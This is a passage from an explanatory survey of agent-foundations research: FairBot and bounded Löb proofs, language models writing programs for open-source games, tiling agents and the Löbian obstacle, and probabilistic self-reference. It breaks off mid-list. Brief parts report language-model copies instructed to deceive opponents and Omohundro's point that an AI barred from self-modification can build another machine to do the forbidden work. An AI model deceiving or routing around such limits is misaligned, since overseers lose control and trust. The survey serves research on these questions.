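### What the result requires

The paper asks whether its theorems mean that sufficiently intelligent, rational agents will cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, and answers "In a word, no, not yet." The theorems require each program to see the opponent's real code. If a player could show one program and run another, FairBot's proof would be about the wrong program. People can't read each other nearly this well. The authors thought governments and companies might be a closer comparison, but they didn't think applying the theorems to them would be straightforward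 either.

Two DefectBots are also a program equilibrium, because no program can get more than 1 against DefectBot. The theorem shows that a player can safely submit FairBot, but not that the other player will submit a program that cooperates with it. She risks little, though, because FairBot gets 1 against DefectBot, as any defector would.

A more technical problem is that the proof search is unlimited, so a program that never finds a proof would search forever without defecting. The group wrote software that calculates the result of a game between two modal agents from their logical descriptions, without searching through proofs, but this does not help a program that has to read an unfamiliar opponent's code. The paper says that programs that search only for proofs up to a certain length would also work, because logicians already knew versions of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length.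 Slepnev had needed such a version of the theorem in a draft he posted on LessWrong, *Loebian cooperation version 2*. He stated one but left its proof blank, and told a reader that finding the right formulation was "surprisingly tricky".

### Critch's theorem

Andrew Critch, then at MIRI, supplied a full proof in 2016. His program FairBotₖ searches for a proof shorter than k characters that its opponent will cooperate. If k is tiny, it finds no proof and defects. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two such programs would do against each other if k were huge. All of them either predicted that both would run out of proofs to check and defect, or gave an invalid argument for cooperation.

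Let □(n, P) mean that a proof system T has a proof of P of at most n characters. Let p(k) be a statement about the number k, and let f(k) be a length limit that grows with k. Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem says:

If T ⊢ "for all k, □(f(k), p(k)) → p(k)", then there is a number K such that T ⊢ "for all k > K, p(k)".

His proof follows the usual one while keeping track of how long each proof gets. If a proof of P → Q is a characters long and a proof of P is b characters long, combining them gives a proof of Q that is at most a + b + c characters long, where c is a constant. The limit f(k) has to grow fast enough to leave room for these additions. With an efficient proof system, it only needs to grow faster than the logarithm of k, which is roughly the number of digits needed to write k.

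To apply the theorem, let p(k) be "FairBotₖ cooperates with FairBotₖ", and let f(k) be k. If a search up to length k finds a proof of p(k), FairBotₖ cooperates, so p(k) is true. T proves this implication for every k, because it follows from the program's code. By the theorem, FairBotₖ therefore cooperates with its copy whenever k is greater than K.

Critch also proved a result for programs that are not copies of each other. He calls a program "G-fair" if it cooperates whenever it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates, and searches through longer proofs when the opponent's code is longer. The function G sets how much longer, and it has to grow fast enough. Any two G-fair programs cooperate with each other if their limits on proof length are large enough, even if they have little else in common.

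This answers the objection that FairBot needs unlimited computation, but it doesn't make FairBot practical. The theorem shows that K exists but not how large it is, and the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length. With 50 symbols, there are about 10¹⁷⁰ texts of just 100 characters. A reader of Slepnev's 2010 post had suggested that each program provide a proof along with its code. The opponent would then only need to check the proof, which is much easier than finding one.

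Critch concluded that causal decision theory does not adequately describe programs like these. A FairBot benefits when its opponent reads its code, which happens before the FairBot outputs its choice. As in Newcomb's problem, a causal decision theorist would therefore have reason to submit a program that does not follow causal decision theory.

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, uses simulation instead of proofs. His program cooperates with some small probability, e, and otherwise simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's simulated move. When two of these programs meet, each level of simulation has a chance e of being the last, so the chain ends after about 1/e levels on average. The last level cooperates, and every level above copies that move. The program is easy to write and also cooperates with FairBot, but a program that always defects can exploit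 it a fraction e of the time.

### Language models that read each other's programs

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether language models can read and write programs for such games. They first gave models the code of 239 existing strategies for the *repeated* prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini did best, with about 88% correct. It still got 84% when the researchers replaced all the names in the code with meaningless strings, so it was not relying mainly on the names. Models did worse on strategies that involved chance.

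In another experiment, copies of the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play each other. Each program played ten rounds and could read the opponent's current code while it ran. Each copy then saw what its opponent had submitted and wrote a new program, for ten versions in all. The researchers told some copies to maximise their score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped. The deceptive copies did not do much better than their opponents.

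The first versions of the programs relied most on reading the opponent's code, and later versions did so much less. In the prisoner's dilemma, the programs became simpler and moved towards variants of "tit for tat", which copies the opponent's last move. The researchers then used the average scores to simulate a population in which the more successful types spread. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative copies was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones. In a more complicated coin-collecting game, the copies that only maximised their score took over.

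In these games, an opponent can punish a program in the next round, which gives the program a reason to cooperate that FairBot never has. The programs did not have to prove anything about their opponents, and the researchers did not use formal verification. The experiments show that language models can work with readable strategies, but they do not test whether models would cooperate in a single game with a stranger, as FairBot was designed to do.

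## Tiling agents and the Löbian obstacle, 2012–2013

FairBot cooperates when it finds a proof about what another program will do. An AI that replaces itself with a better version needs a similar proof, but the new program may be much cleverer than the old one and will take over all its work. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied this case and refined their results with Bárász and Christiano at the November 2012 workshop. They worked on the results again at a second workshop in April 2013 and released a draft of about 20,000 words that June.

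"Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle" (2013) treats self-modification as a way of building a successor. The AI (the "parent") writes a program, starts it and hands over control, and the logic is the same whether or not the new program runs on the same computer. The paper calls an agent *tiling* if, under its decision rule, it approves of building successors much like itself, with the same goals. Each successor can then approve the next, so the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

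In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the post that announced the draft, Yudkowsky explained why he wanted something like proof. If each rewrite had an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of corrupting the AI's goals, the chance that the goals would survive 1,000 rewrites would be about 37%. He thought testing each new version on sample problems was unsuitable where one mistake could be catastrophic. A proof is as reliable as its axioms, so if those are true, the thousandth proof is as safe as the first. He had in mind only certain rewrites made inside a computer chip that behaves almost exactly as designed, such as changes to the code that represents the goals.

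### Trusting a successor without predicting it

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted an agent to be able to approve a successor without working out exactly what it would do. They called this the *Vingean principle*, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. For example, the programmer of a strong chess program can have good reason to expect it to win, even though she cannot predict all its moves. If she could, she could play as well as it does. In the formal models, the parent may prove statements of the form "whatever the successor does, it will be safe", but it may not rely on knowing which particular action the successor will take.

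They also wanted an agent to treat its own program as part of the world. Without this requirement, the agent could easily avoid the Löbian obstacle by judging outward acts on whether they achieve the goal, and changes to its own program on whether the new program follows the same rules. It would approve a copy of itself by comparing the code, without having to show that its proofs are true. Yudkowsky had suggested a separate test of this kind for the Gödel machine in 2004.

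It is hard to decide what counts as inside the AI, because adding a processor changes both the AI and the world. Omohundro also pointed out that an AI forbidden to change itself can build another machine to do the forbidden work.

### The obstacle

Let G be the goal and T the proof system. The parent takes an action only if T proves that taking it achieves G. The successor follows the same rule with the same T. For simplicity, assume T also proves that the successor will take some action once built.

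For each act b, let S(b) be the statement "if the successor does b, then G is achieved". The parent tries to prove that building the successor achieves G:

1. If I build the successor, it will do some act, b.
2. It does b only if T proves S(b), so □S(b) is true.
3. If □S(b), then S(b).
4. So S(b) is true, and since the successor does b, G is achieved.

The parent can get the first two lines from the successor's code. Line 3 is the claim that T's proof is right. Since the parent does not know which act the successor will choose, T has to prove line 3 for every b. By Löb's theorem, T then also proves S(b) for every b.

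Suppose one available act would destroy the only machine capable of achieving G. T would prove that even this act achieves G, and the successor's rule would allow it. If the successor then did it, T would have proved something false. A sound T therefore cannot prove line 3 for this act, so the parent cannot approve the successor by this argument, a problem known as the *Löbian obstacle*. It arises even if the successor is an exact copy of the parent, because both use T.

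A commenter on the announcement pointed out that an agent can face a similar question without rewriting its code. When deciding whether to gather more information, a sophisticated agent should expect its later self to use that information well, which is a form of trust in its own future reasoning.

### Two repairs that fail

One idea for letting the agent accept more than direct proofs of safety would make it accept any act. Under this idea, an act is *acceptable* if it is safe or if T proves that it is acceptable. The hope is that a chain of such proofs must eventually end in a proof of safety. But if A(b) means "b is acceptable", the definition immediately gives □A(b) → A(b). By Löb's theorem, T then proves A(b) for every b.

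Another idea is to let the agent act if, for some number of layers, T proves that T proves, and so on, that the act is safe. The parent would then know that T proves that such a number exists. To conclude that the number does exist, the parent would have to trust T's proof, which is the step it was trying to avoid.

### Weaker systems for each generation

Löb's theorem allows a system to trust a weaker one. For example, let T+1 be T with added axioms stating that whatever T proves is true, T+2 be T+1 with similar axioms about T+1, and so on.

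An agent that uses T+3 can approve a successor that uses T+2. That successor can approve one that uses T+1, which can approve one that uses T. The agent that uses T has no lower level to give its own successor, so the sequence ends after three successors.

Starting with a stronger system only delays the end of the line of successors. A system called T+ω includes the axioms of T+n for every whole number n. An agent that uses T+ω must choose a particular n for its successor, however large, and the line can then continue for only n more generations. There are levels far above ω, but any series of steps down through them ends after finitely many steps.

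Each generation can also prove less mathematics than the one before. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a branching tree, which grows new heads after each cut. The player always wins eventually, however she plays. For any given height, Peano arithmetic proves that she beats every hydra of that height, but it does not prove that she beats hydras of all heights. The extra axioms one level up are enough to prove the general statement. A parent at that level could therefore solve a problem that its successor could not, which defeats the purpose of self-improvement.

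### An endless series of systems

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff then looked for a series that never runs out. Suppose T₀ trusts T₁, T₁ trusts T₂, and so on for ever. Each system includes T, so no successor falls below T's strength. Each system Tₙ has, for every statement P, the axiom:

□ₙ₊₁P → P, where □ₙ₊₁P means that Tₙ₊₁ proves P

The series fails in this simple form. The systems differ only in their numbers, so T₀ can prove that adding one to each system number in a T₀ proof turns it into a T₁ proof. This means T₀ can prove that T₁ proves every statement T₀ proves, provided the statement doesn't mention the numbers. Since T₀ can also prove that such statements are true if T₁ proves them, it can prove that they are true if T₀ itself proves them. By Löb's theorem, T₀ is therefore inconsistent.

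The repair adds a condition to each axiom:

ψ(n) → (□ₙ₊₁P → P)

Here ψ(n) is the statement that the number n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF, the standard axioms of set theory. If ZF is consistent, ψ(n) is true for every n, and T can verify each case by a finite calculation. Each agent can therefore trust its immediate successor. But T cannot prove that ψ(n) holds for *all* n, because this would prove that ZF is consistent. T₀ would need the general statement to show that it can move every proof up a level, so the argument that made the simple series inconsistent no longer works.

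The systems are consistent if ZF is, but they prove that ZF is inconsistent, which almost no mathematician believes. T₀, for example, proves that it would be inconsistent if ψ(n) held for every n. It therefore proves that ψ(n) fails for some n, and such a failure would mean that ZF is inconsistent. The parent can approve an endless line of successors, but only by using a system that proves a falsehood.

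### The procrastination paradox

An agent that trusts its successors can also put off a task for ever. Suppose it has to switch on a lamp, and any day will do. Each day, it waits if it can prove that the lamp will still come on later, and otherwise it switches the lamp on. On day n, it uses Tₙ, and reasons as follows:

1. Suppose I wait today.
2. Tomorrow, my successor will either switch on the lamp or wait.
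3. If it waits, it will have proved in Tₙ₊₁ that the lamp will come on later.
4. I trust Tₙ₊₁, so the lamp will come on later.
5. Either way, the lamp will come on, so I can wait.

The next day's agent reasons in the same way, as does every agent after it, so the lamp never comes on, even though each agent has a valid proof from its axioms that the lamp will come on. MIRI's researchers called this the procrastination paradox.

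No contradiction appears, because no single day refutes the claim that the lamp will come on *some* day. The axioms of T₀ are true only in a structure that contains extra "numbers" larger than 0, 1, 2 and all the rest. In that structure, the lamp comes on and ZF's contradiction turns up at one of these extra numbers. Consistency is therefore too weak a requirement for a system that an AI uses to make plans.

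### The parametric method

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's other solution uses one system for all generations. They add to T a symbol, k, which stands for a whole number that the axioms do not specify. The new system, Tₖ, has this axiom for every statement P:

If k > 0 and Tₖ proves P, then P is true with k − 1 in place of k.

Tₖ can therefore infer a statement from the fact that Tₖ proves it, but each such inference lowers k by one. This is consistent, assuming that the axioms of T are true of the ordinary numbers. When k is 0, the added axiom is vacuous, so everything Tₖ proves is true. When k is 1, the added axiom amounts to the claim that everything Tₖ proves is true when k is 0, which we have just shown. The same argument works for every later number.

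An agent can use Tₖ to check that its acts are safe. Its rule is to do an act only if Tₖ proves that no harm will follow for the next k steps. To approve a successor with the same rule, it considers two cases:

- If k = 0, there are no steps to check.
- If k > 0, the parent checks directly that building the successor does no harm in the first step. The successor then acts only if Tₖ proves that its act is safe for k steps. By the new axiom, the act is safe for k − 1 steps. Together with the first step, that makes k.

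So the parent can approve a successor that uses exactly the same system. The proof works for every number k, so we can conclude from outside the system that the line of agents is safe for any number of steps.

A version of this rule also prevents procrastination. Suppose the agent may wait only if Tₖ proves that, if it waits, the lamp will come on within k days. When k is 0, this means the lamp will come on today. If the agent waited because of such a proof, Tₖ would have proved a statement that is false when k = 0, and we know it never does that. The agent therefore switches on the lamp at once. It cannot leave the job to a successor, even a reliable one, so the method works better for avoiding harm than for delegating tasks.

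This is the more attractive of the two solutions because it does not require the agent to accept a falsehood about set theory. Its weakness is that k does not correspond to anything in the agent's situation. We know the proof works for every value of k, but the agent has to reason as if its trust might run out after k steps, with no reason to think so.

### Sensors, probabilities and limited computing time

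So far, the agents know everything relevant about their environment. A real successor would have sensors and learn things its parent did not know. The parent could check in advance that the successor would act safely for every combination of readings, but 30 yes-or-no sensors produce more than a billion combinations.

It would be easier to prove that the successor accepts a reading only if it is true, and that adding true information to a safe agent leaves it safe. To express this, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff used set theory to define truth about the environment. The parent then needed a stronger set theory than its successor, so each generation would again have to use a weaker theory than the one before. They expected the parametric method to fix this but had not written out a proof.

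Probabilities cause a different problem. The paper first describes an agent with two parts, an untrusted one that suggests proofs and a trusted one that checks them. If the untrusted part withholds a proof, the agent may miss an opportunity, but it never accepts a bad action. That guarantee fails when the agent acts on expected utility. Suppose the agent accepts any bet worth at least $20 on average. It accepts a bet that pays $50 on heads and $10 on tails, which is worth $30 on average. But if the untrusted part has already seen the coin land tails and does not mention it, the agent has accepted a bet that will pay only $10.

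They solved this by making the successor observe every uncertain quantity before acting. This restores the parent's trust, but the agent can no longer act on a probability. If its axioms gave a quantity the value 0.7 and it later observed that the value was 1, it would have to accept that 0.7 = 1. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* calls the extension "very crude" in its abstract and says there that the basic decision rule for such agents remains an open problem.

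The authors also had no good rule for an agent with limited computing time. It cannot compare every possible act, so it cannot maximise expected utility. They considered two alternatives:

- *Satisficing* means accepting any plan that is good enough. Suppose the target is an expected utility of 2 × 10¹⁵, and the agent finds an act worth 10¹⁶. It could do that act with a 30% chance, do nothing with a 60% chance, and destroy 10¹⁶ units of value with a 10% chance. The average is exactly 2 × 10¹⁵, so the plan passes.
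- *Meliorising* means replacing the current plan whenever a better one turns up. Suppose an AI has to protect humanity from an asteroid, and its current plan is to do nothing. If the first alternative it finds saves 1,000 people and then shuts the AI down, it will accept, and lose its chance to save billions.

The Gödel machine avoids the second mistake by counting what it might find later as part of the value of not switching. But Yudkowsky considered Schmidhuber's rule underspecified. He said the draft was very far from how a realistic AI would work, and compared it to describing a perfect chess player with unlimited computing power. He argued that someone who cannot do even that is too confused about chess to write a practical program.

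### Weaver's reply

In December, Weaver (2013) answered the draft in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*. He is a mathematician at Washington University in St. Louis and had taken part in a MIRI workshop on reflection in logic that month. He began with a machine that builds an assistant only to help with proofs. The assistant reports that it has proved A, a statement that would permit the machine to act. The machine knows that the assistant uses the same proof system, S, but still cannot conclude that A is true without checking the proof line by line.

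A designer could simply allow the machine to act whenever it knows that A is *provable*. But the machine might be able to prove only that A is either true or provable, without being able to prove which. It might also need to know that A(n) is true for all n, but be able to prove only that S proves A(n) for each n. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had asked whether some system could always move from the second of these to the first. Weaver showed that no consistent system containing Peano arithmetic can:

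1. Let A(n) be "n does not encode a proof in S that 0 = 1".
2. If n does not encode such a proof, a finite calculation shows this, so S proves A(n).
3. If n does encode such a proof, S is inconsistent and proves everything, including A(n).
4. S can follow this reasoning, so S proves that it proves A(n) for each n.
5. If S could move from this to "A(n) is true for all n", it would have proved its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out.

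His solution was to add the concept of an *assertible* statement, one that has a perfect rational justification. In his system, any true statement is assertible, but there is no axiom that assertible statements are true. The enlarged system can then prove that all its own theorems are assertible. Löb's theorem does not apply, because the system cannot infer that a statement is true from the fact that it is assertible.

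Weaver then changed the rule for acting so that if a statement A permits an act, "A is assertible" permits it too. A machine that learns that A is provable can conclude that A is assertible, and act. It can do the same if it learns that A is either true or provable, or that each A(n) is provable. Weaver proved that if the original arithmetic is sound, the enlarged system never proves that a false arithmetical statement is assertible. This makes the rule safe for arithmetic, but the proof comes from outside the machine, and the designers' reasons for trusting the rule are stronger than anything the machine can prove.

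A successor that acts for itself is harder, because the parent has to approve every judgement it might make. One option is to let the successor think but not act. Otherwise, Weaver proposed that each agent act only on a proof that its goal is assertible to a certain depth, where depth 2 means "it is assertible that the goal is assertible", and so on. The depths are c₁ for the first agent, c₂ for the second and c₃ for the third, with:

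c₁ = c₂ + 1, c₂ = c₃ + 1, and so on for ever

The second agent acts if it has proved that its goal is assertible to depth c₂. The first agent knows that whatever the second proves is assertible, which adds one layer and gives c₁, the depth it needs. Each depth must therefore be one greater than the next, and no ordinary whole numbers can satisfy this for the whole series, because they would eventually fall below zero. The axioms are consistent only because any single proof uses finitely many of them.

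Like the series based on ZF, this describes numbers that do not exist in ordinary arithmetic. Weaver thought something like this was probably unavoidable unless someone fundamentally changed the problem. Later work on the idea still lacks the step from "assertible" to "true". *A formal system for reasoning about assertibility, truth, and meaningfulness* (2025) compares that step to a system affirming its own consistency, and allows only the weaker rule that you may infer P once you have proved that P is assertible.

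### Later work on reflection

Fallenstein and Soares kept working on agents that act on proofs after their 2014 paper on agents like Gödel machines. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* refers readers to *Vingean Reflection: Reliable Reasoning for Self-Improving Agents*, which Soares posted in January 2015. Vingean reflection is reasoning about a successor cleverer than oneself. Fallenstein and Soares argued that the usual model of an expected utility maximiser does not show how to do this, because it assumes an agent that can work out the best response to every situation its successor might face. They considered proof the best available model of more abstract reasoning, though they did not expect real AIs to rely on it entirely.

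The obstacle also affects logics that were not designed for AI. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) examines the standard logics of knowledge and belief, which game theorists and computer scientists use to model agents. Many assume that an agent knows what follows from its knowledge, knows what it knows, and knows every theorem of the logic. The proof of Löb's theorem uses the same three properties of provability, so the theorem applies if the agent can also form sentences about its own knowledge. With the common further axiom that whatever the agent knows is true, the theorem implies that the agent knows everything, including falsehoods. For belief, the milder axiom that the agent never believes a contradiction is enough to make the logic inconsistent. The paper proposes two weaker logics that avoid these problems.

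### Understanding Trust

In April 2013, Stuart Armstrong pointed out that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. The theorem depends partly on the fact that if a theory T proves a statement P, T also proves that T proves P. An agent that is only roughly sure of its own probabilities need not satisfy any similar condition. Armstrong did not show that such an agent would tile. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport tried to show this for updateless decision theory in *Understanding Trust* (2025), and they describe their results as mathematical sketches.

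In this research, one agent trusts another if, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify the other. An agent tiles if its earlier selves trust its later ones. The definition of trust also covers an AI that is content to let humans decide whether to shut it down.

Their first theorem is about UDT1.1, Dai's repaired version of UDT, which chooses a complete policy at the start. They assume that the world is fair, meaning that results depend only on what the agent outwardly does. In such a world, a robot that rewires itself with a soldering iron does no better than one that goes through the same motions and then behaves as if it had been rewired. Any policy that includes self-modification has an equally good counterpart without it, so the agent never has a reason to prefer the modification. Demski and colleagues were not satisfied with this result, because one calculation fixes all the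 agent's actions in advance and its earlier self never has to trust a later self whose choices it cannot predict.

UDT1.0, Dai's original version, can fail to coordinate with itself because it chooses each act separately, and it would then have a reason to turn itself into a UDT1.1 agent. The second theorem shows that UDT1.0 tiles if such failures never arise, but that assumption comes close to assuming the conclusion.

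The third theorem asks the agent to reason about its own future choices. It has five assumptions:

- *Limited Self-Modification*: each modification changes the agent's response to exactly one observation and cannot force further modifications.
- *Fine-Grained Fairness*: modifying itself to do something later is worth the same as pretending to modify itself and then doing it anyway.
- *Knowledge of Decision Procedure*: the agent is certain that it will choose by UDT1.0, though it need not know what it will choose.
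- *Action Coordination*: the agent is certain that its best later act, considered alone, is also the best later act in combination with what it does now.
- *Faith in Joint Argmax*: the agent expects to do at least as well by leaving the later act to that best combination, without knowing what it is, as by any pair of acts it could specify now.

In the proof, the first two assumptions imply that a modification only fixes one later act in advance. The fifth implies that the agent expects to do at least as well if the later act is whichever one the best combination turns out to include. The third and fourth imply that its later self will choose that act without being modified. The agent therefore gains nothing by modifying itself.

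This satisfies the Vingean principle in one respect, because the agent does not know which act it will choose. But under the fifth assumption, its estimate of that act's value must be at least as high as if it did know. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and they admit it almost violates the principle. The agent must also assign probabilities to claims about its own probabilities, which requires a separate theory to avoid paradoxes. So the theorem does not yet show that probabilistic agents escape the Löbian obstacle, since a logical agent could not prove that its later reasoning was reliable and this agent has to assume something similar.

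The choice of prior is a further difficulty. An agent that is still working out the mathematics may start with almost arbitrary beliefs about it, and an updateless agent would keep acting on them. Demski and colleagues use a version of counterfactual mugging to illustrate what they want instead. Omega asks you for $10 if a coin lands heads, and pays you $100 if it lands tails and you would have paid after heads. The coin has an unknown bias, and you see some practice tosses first.

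If Omega considers only what you would do after seeing the practice tosses you actually saw, you should use them to estimate the coin's bias, and pay if the chance of heads is below 10/11. If Omega averages over all the practice tosses you might have seen, you should ignore the ones you saw and pay. The goal is an agent that learns from its own calculations in the same way, whenever learning is an advantage, but the proposals for building one are only conjectures.

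### Work since 2025

*Faith in Joint Argmax* may not have to hold exactly. The research note *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* finds that if the agent underestimates its future choice by some amount, it prefers a modification by at most that amount. But for the agent to tile, the error still has to shrink to zero as the agent learns, for all possible modifications at once.

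Some researchers who study self-improving language models have given up on complete proof. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that, given the Löbian obstacle, we should not expect a system to certify its successor fully, and accepts approximate trust over a limited period instead. This is reasonable for language models, which do not act on proofs anyway, but it revives Yudkowsky's original worry that small risks add up over many rewrites.

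Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, prove a different limit on any automatic check of new versions of a program. They score a program 1 if it outputs 1 on a certain input, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the present program scores 0, and someone proposes a replacement that runs the check on itself, then outputs 0 if the check approves it and 1 if the check rejects it. If the check approves the replacement, it scores 0 and is not an improvement. If the check rejects the replacement, it scores 1 and is an improvement. So no check that always finishes can accept every improvement and nothing else. A check that tosses coins and is wrong at most a third of the time is also impossible.

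This does not rule out tiling agents, which are allowed to reject some improvements. The Löbian obstacle is a problem because it makes an agent reject even a copy of itself. Moser and colleagues also show that a reliable check is possible if it measures only what a program does within a fixed time and considers a limited number of proposals. However, they construct a series of rewrites in which each version scores better than the last on the time-limited test but has a worse true score.

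## A probabilistic way around the obstacle, 2012–2013

The Löbian obstacle arises because an agent cannot prove in general that everything its own proof system proves is true. Paul Christiano came to the November 2012 workshop with a slightly weaker requirement. A system that cannot define truth for its own sentences might still assign probabilities to them and have accurate beliefs about those probabilities.

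Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Bárász worked on the idea with him, and in March 2013 the four released a draft, "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic". MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) described the result as a "loophole" in a theorem that the logician Alfred Tarski proved in the 1930s.

### Tarski's theorem

Suppose a language that can express arithmetic also has a predicate True, and that True('A') holds exactly when A does. The quotation marks mean that the language is referring to the sentence A, which it does by using A's code number. The diagonal lemma, which also supplied the self-referring sentence in the proof of Löb's theorem, gives us a sentence G such that:

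G ↔ not True('G')

Let G be the liar sentence, "this sentence is not true". Since True('G') must hold exactly when G does, G is true exactly when it is not true, which is a contradiction. Tarski concluded that a language capable of this kind of self-reference cannot define truth for its own sentences.

One standard response is to define truth for each language in a richer language. For an AI, this brings back the problem of the descending series, in which each successor must use a weaker system than its parent. Another response is to let the liar sentence be neither true nor false. Christiano and his co-authors objected that such a language has no predicate for testing whether a sentence is undefined. Many ordinary statements that a system might make about itself also become undefined.

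### The probabilistic liar

Christiano's system gives every sentence A a probability, P(A). These probabilities are *coherent* if they come from weights on the possible models, which are structures in which every sentence is either true or false. P(A) is then the total weight of the models in which A is true. Every theorem of the underlying theory T gets probability 1.

The language also has a symbol for the system's own probabilities. P(A) is the number the system assigns to A, while P('A') is the system's expression for that number. Nothing so far requires the two to agree, so a coherent system could assign probability 1 both to A and to the statement that P('A') is less than 1.

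Suppose we required the system to know all its probabilities exactly. Let G now be the sentence "my probability for this sentence is below 0.7":

G ↔ P('G') < 0.7

- If P(G) is 0.8, the system knows that its probability is not below 0.7. It is then certain that G is false, so P(G) is 0.
- If P(G) is 0.6, the system knows that its probability is below 0.7. It is then certain that G is true, so P(G) is 1.
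- If P(G) is exactly 0.7, the system knows this too, and is certain that G is false. So P(G) is 0.

Every possible value leads to a contradiction, so exact self-knowledge is impossible. The draft therefore asks for a little less, in what it calls the *reflection principle*. For every sentence A and all fractions a and b:

If a < P(A) < b, then P(a < P('A') < b) = 1.

If the system's probability for A lies strictly between two fractions, the system assigns probability 1 to the statement that it does. It can identify its probability for A to a million decimal places, but it may be unable to identify the exact value.

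The values 0.8 and 0.6 still lead to contradictions, but 0.7 no longer does. The system assigns probability 1 to its probability for G being between 0.69 and 0.71, and between 0.699 and 0.701, but no such interval rules out a value slightly below 0.7. Since G means that the probability is below 0.7, the system assigns a 70% chance to it being slightly below 0.7 and a 30% chance to it being exactly 0.7 or slightly above.

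Here, "slightly" means by less than any positive fraction. Two different ordinary numbers can't be that close, so the models must contain infinitesimal numbers, much as the endless series of proof systems required extra whole numbers. *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* quotes the draft's conclusion, which attributes Tarski's result to the "infinite precision" that complete certainty requires.

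Abram Demski had noticed part of this in August 2009. In *self-referential probability theory*, he reported that somebody had found a flaw in his argument. The ordinary liar argument relies on inferring "X is true" from X, but we cannot infer "the probability of X is 1" from X. Demski concluded that self-referential probabilities seemed consistent, at least for the most obvious version of the paradox.

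Löb's theorem also has no direct counterpart in Christiano's system. If Peano arithmetic proved "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1", it would prove 0 = 1. Christiano's system assigns 0 = 1 a probability of 0, so it assigns probability 1 to the statement that this probability is below 0.01. It therefore also assigns probability 1 to "if the probability of 0 = 1 is above 0.99, then 0 = 1", which holds whenever its condition is false, and the probability of 0 = 1 can still be 0.

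However, the principle settles less than Löb's theorem does. Löb's theorem implies that a sentence asserting its own provability is provable. But if H means "my probability for this sentence is above 0.7", then under the principle P(H) could be 0, 0.7 or 1. *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic* grew out of an attempt to prove a probabilistic version of the theorem that would help with sentences like H.

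### Why a consistent assignment exists

The liar sentence alone has a solution, but the principle has to hold for every sentence at once. The draft proves that this is possible with a fixed-point theorem:

1. Take the set of all coherent assignments that give the theorems of T a probability of 1.
2. For each assignment P in this set, list every true statement about it of the form a < P(A) < b.
3. Let f(P) be the set of assignments that are certain of everything on P's list.
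4. Show that some P belongs to its own f(P). It is then certain of every statement on its own list, as the principle requires.

We can see how this works by looking only at the liar sentence. Suppose an assignment gives G the probability x. The assignments that are certain of everything on its list can give G these probabilities:

| x | Possible probabilities for G |
|---|---|
| Below 0.7 | 1 |
| Exactly 0.7 | Anything from 0 to 1 |
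| Above 0.7 | 0 |

On a graph, this is a line that runs along the top, drops vertically at 0.7, and continues along the bottom. The diagonal, where the new probability equals the old one, has to cross this line, and does so at 0.7. If the system had to know its probabilities exactly, the middle row would contain only 0. The line would then have a gap, and the diagonal would pass through the gap.

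A suitably general form of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which game theorists use to prove that equilibria exist, extends this picture to infinitely many sentences. The theorem requires that any mixture of two permitted assignments is also permitted, and that the graph has no gaps. The strict inequalities in the reflection principle ensure the second condition. If P(A) is strictly between a and b, the same is true of every assignment close enough to P, so those assignments impose the same requirement.

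### What the result did not provide

When Yudkowsky announced the result, he warned that the proof showed a suitable assignment exists but not how to compute it. No program can compute one, even roughly. A program that did could tell probabilities near 1 from probabilities near 0, and so could separate the provable sentences of arithmetic from the disprovable ones, which logicians already knew to be impossible.

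He also said that nobody yet had an account of a self-modifying agent that used the system. One difficulty is that the system obeys the reflection principle but cannot believe it. Let L be the sentence "my probability for this sentence is below 1":

1. Suppose P(L) is below 1. By the principle, the system is certain of this, so it is certain of L, and P(L) is 1 after all. So P(L) must be 1.
2. If the system believed the principle and knew that its probabilities were coherent, it could follow step 1 itself. It would conclude that its probability for L is 1, and that L is therefore false.
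3. P(L) would then be 0, which contradicts step 1.

The system must assign probability 0 to the claim that the principle holds and its probabilities are coherent. If that claim were true, L would be false, and a system with P(L) = 1 assigns probability 0 to L being false. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* reaches this conclusion but leaves open whether the system could believe a weaker principle.

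Step 1 also leaves the system certain of a false sentence, because P(L) is 1, which makes L false. The error is infinitesimal, but it concerns the system's own reliability, which a parent system has to judge when it builds a successor.

The procrastination paradox also survives the change to probabilities. Suppose that on each day an agent waits if it gives at least a 99% probability to some *later* agent switching on the lamp. Otherwise, it switches on the lamp itself. All the agents use the same reflective assignment and know the rule:

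1. Suppose that on day 5 the probability is below 99%.
2. A switch after day 6 is also a switch after day 5, so the probability on day 6 cannot be higher. It is below 99% as well.
3. By the reflection principle, the system is certain of this, and therefore certain that the agent on day 6 will switch on the lamp.
4. The probability on day 5 is then 100%, which contradicts step 1.

The same reasoning applies to all the other days, so each agent is at least 99% confident that a later agent will act, and the lamp never comes on.

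A general theorem about agents that use proofs suggests why this is hard to avoid. Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong considered any infinite sequence of theories that extend Peano arithmetic, in which each theory proves that the next is sound. They showed that every theory in such a sequence is true only in structures with extra, nonstandard numbers. MIRI wrote up the result after a workshop in December 2013.

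### How mathematicians and philosophers responded

John Baez, the mathematician who had interviewed Yudkowsky in 2011, started a discussion of the draft. One question was whether its definition of coherence was right. The draft claimed that three conditions were enough:

- P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B).
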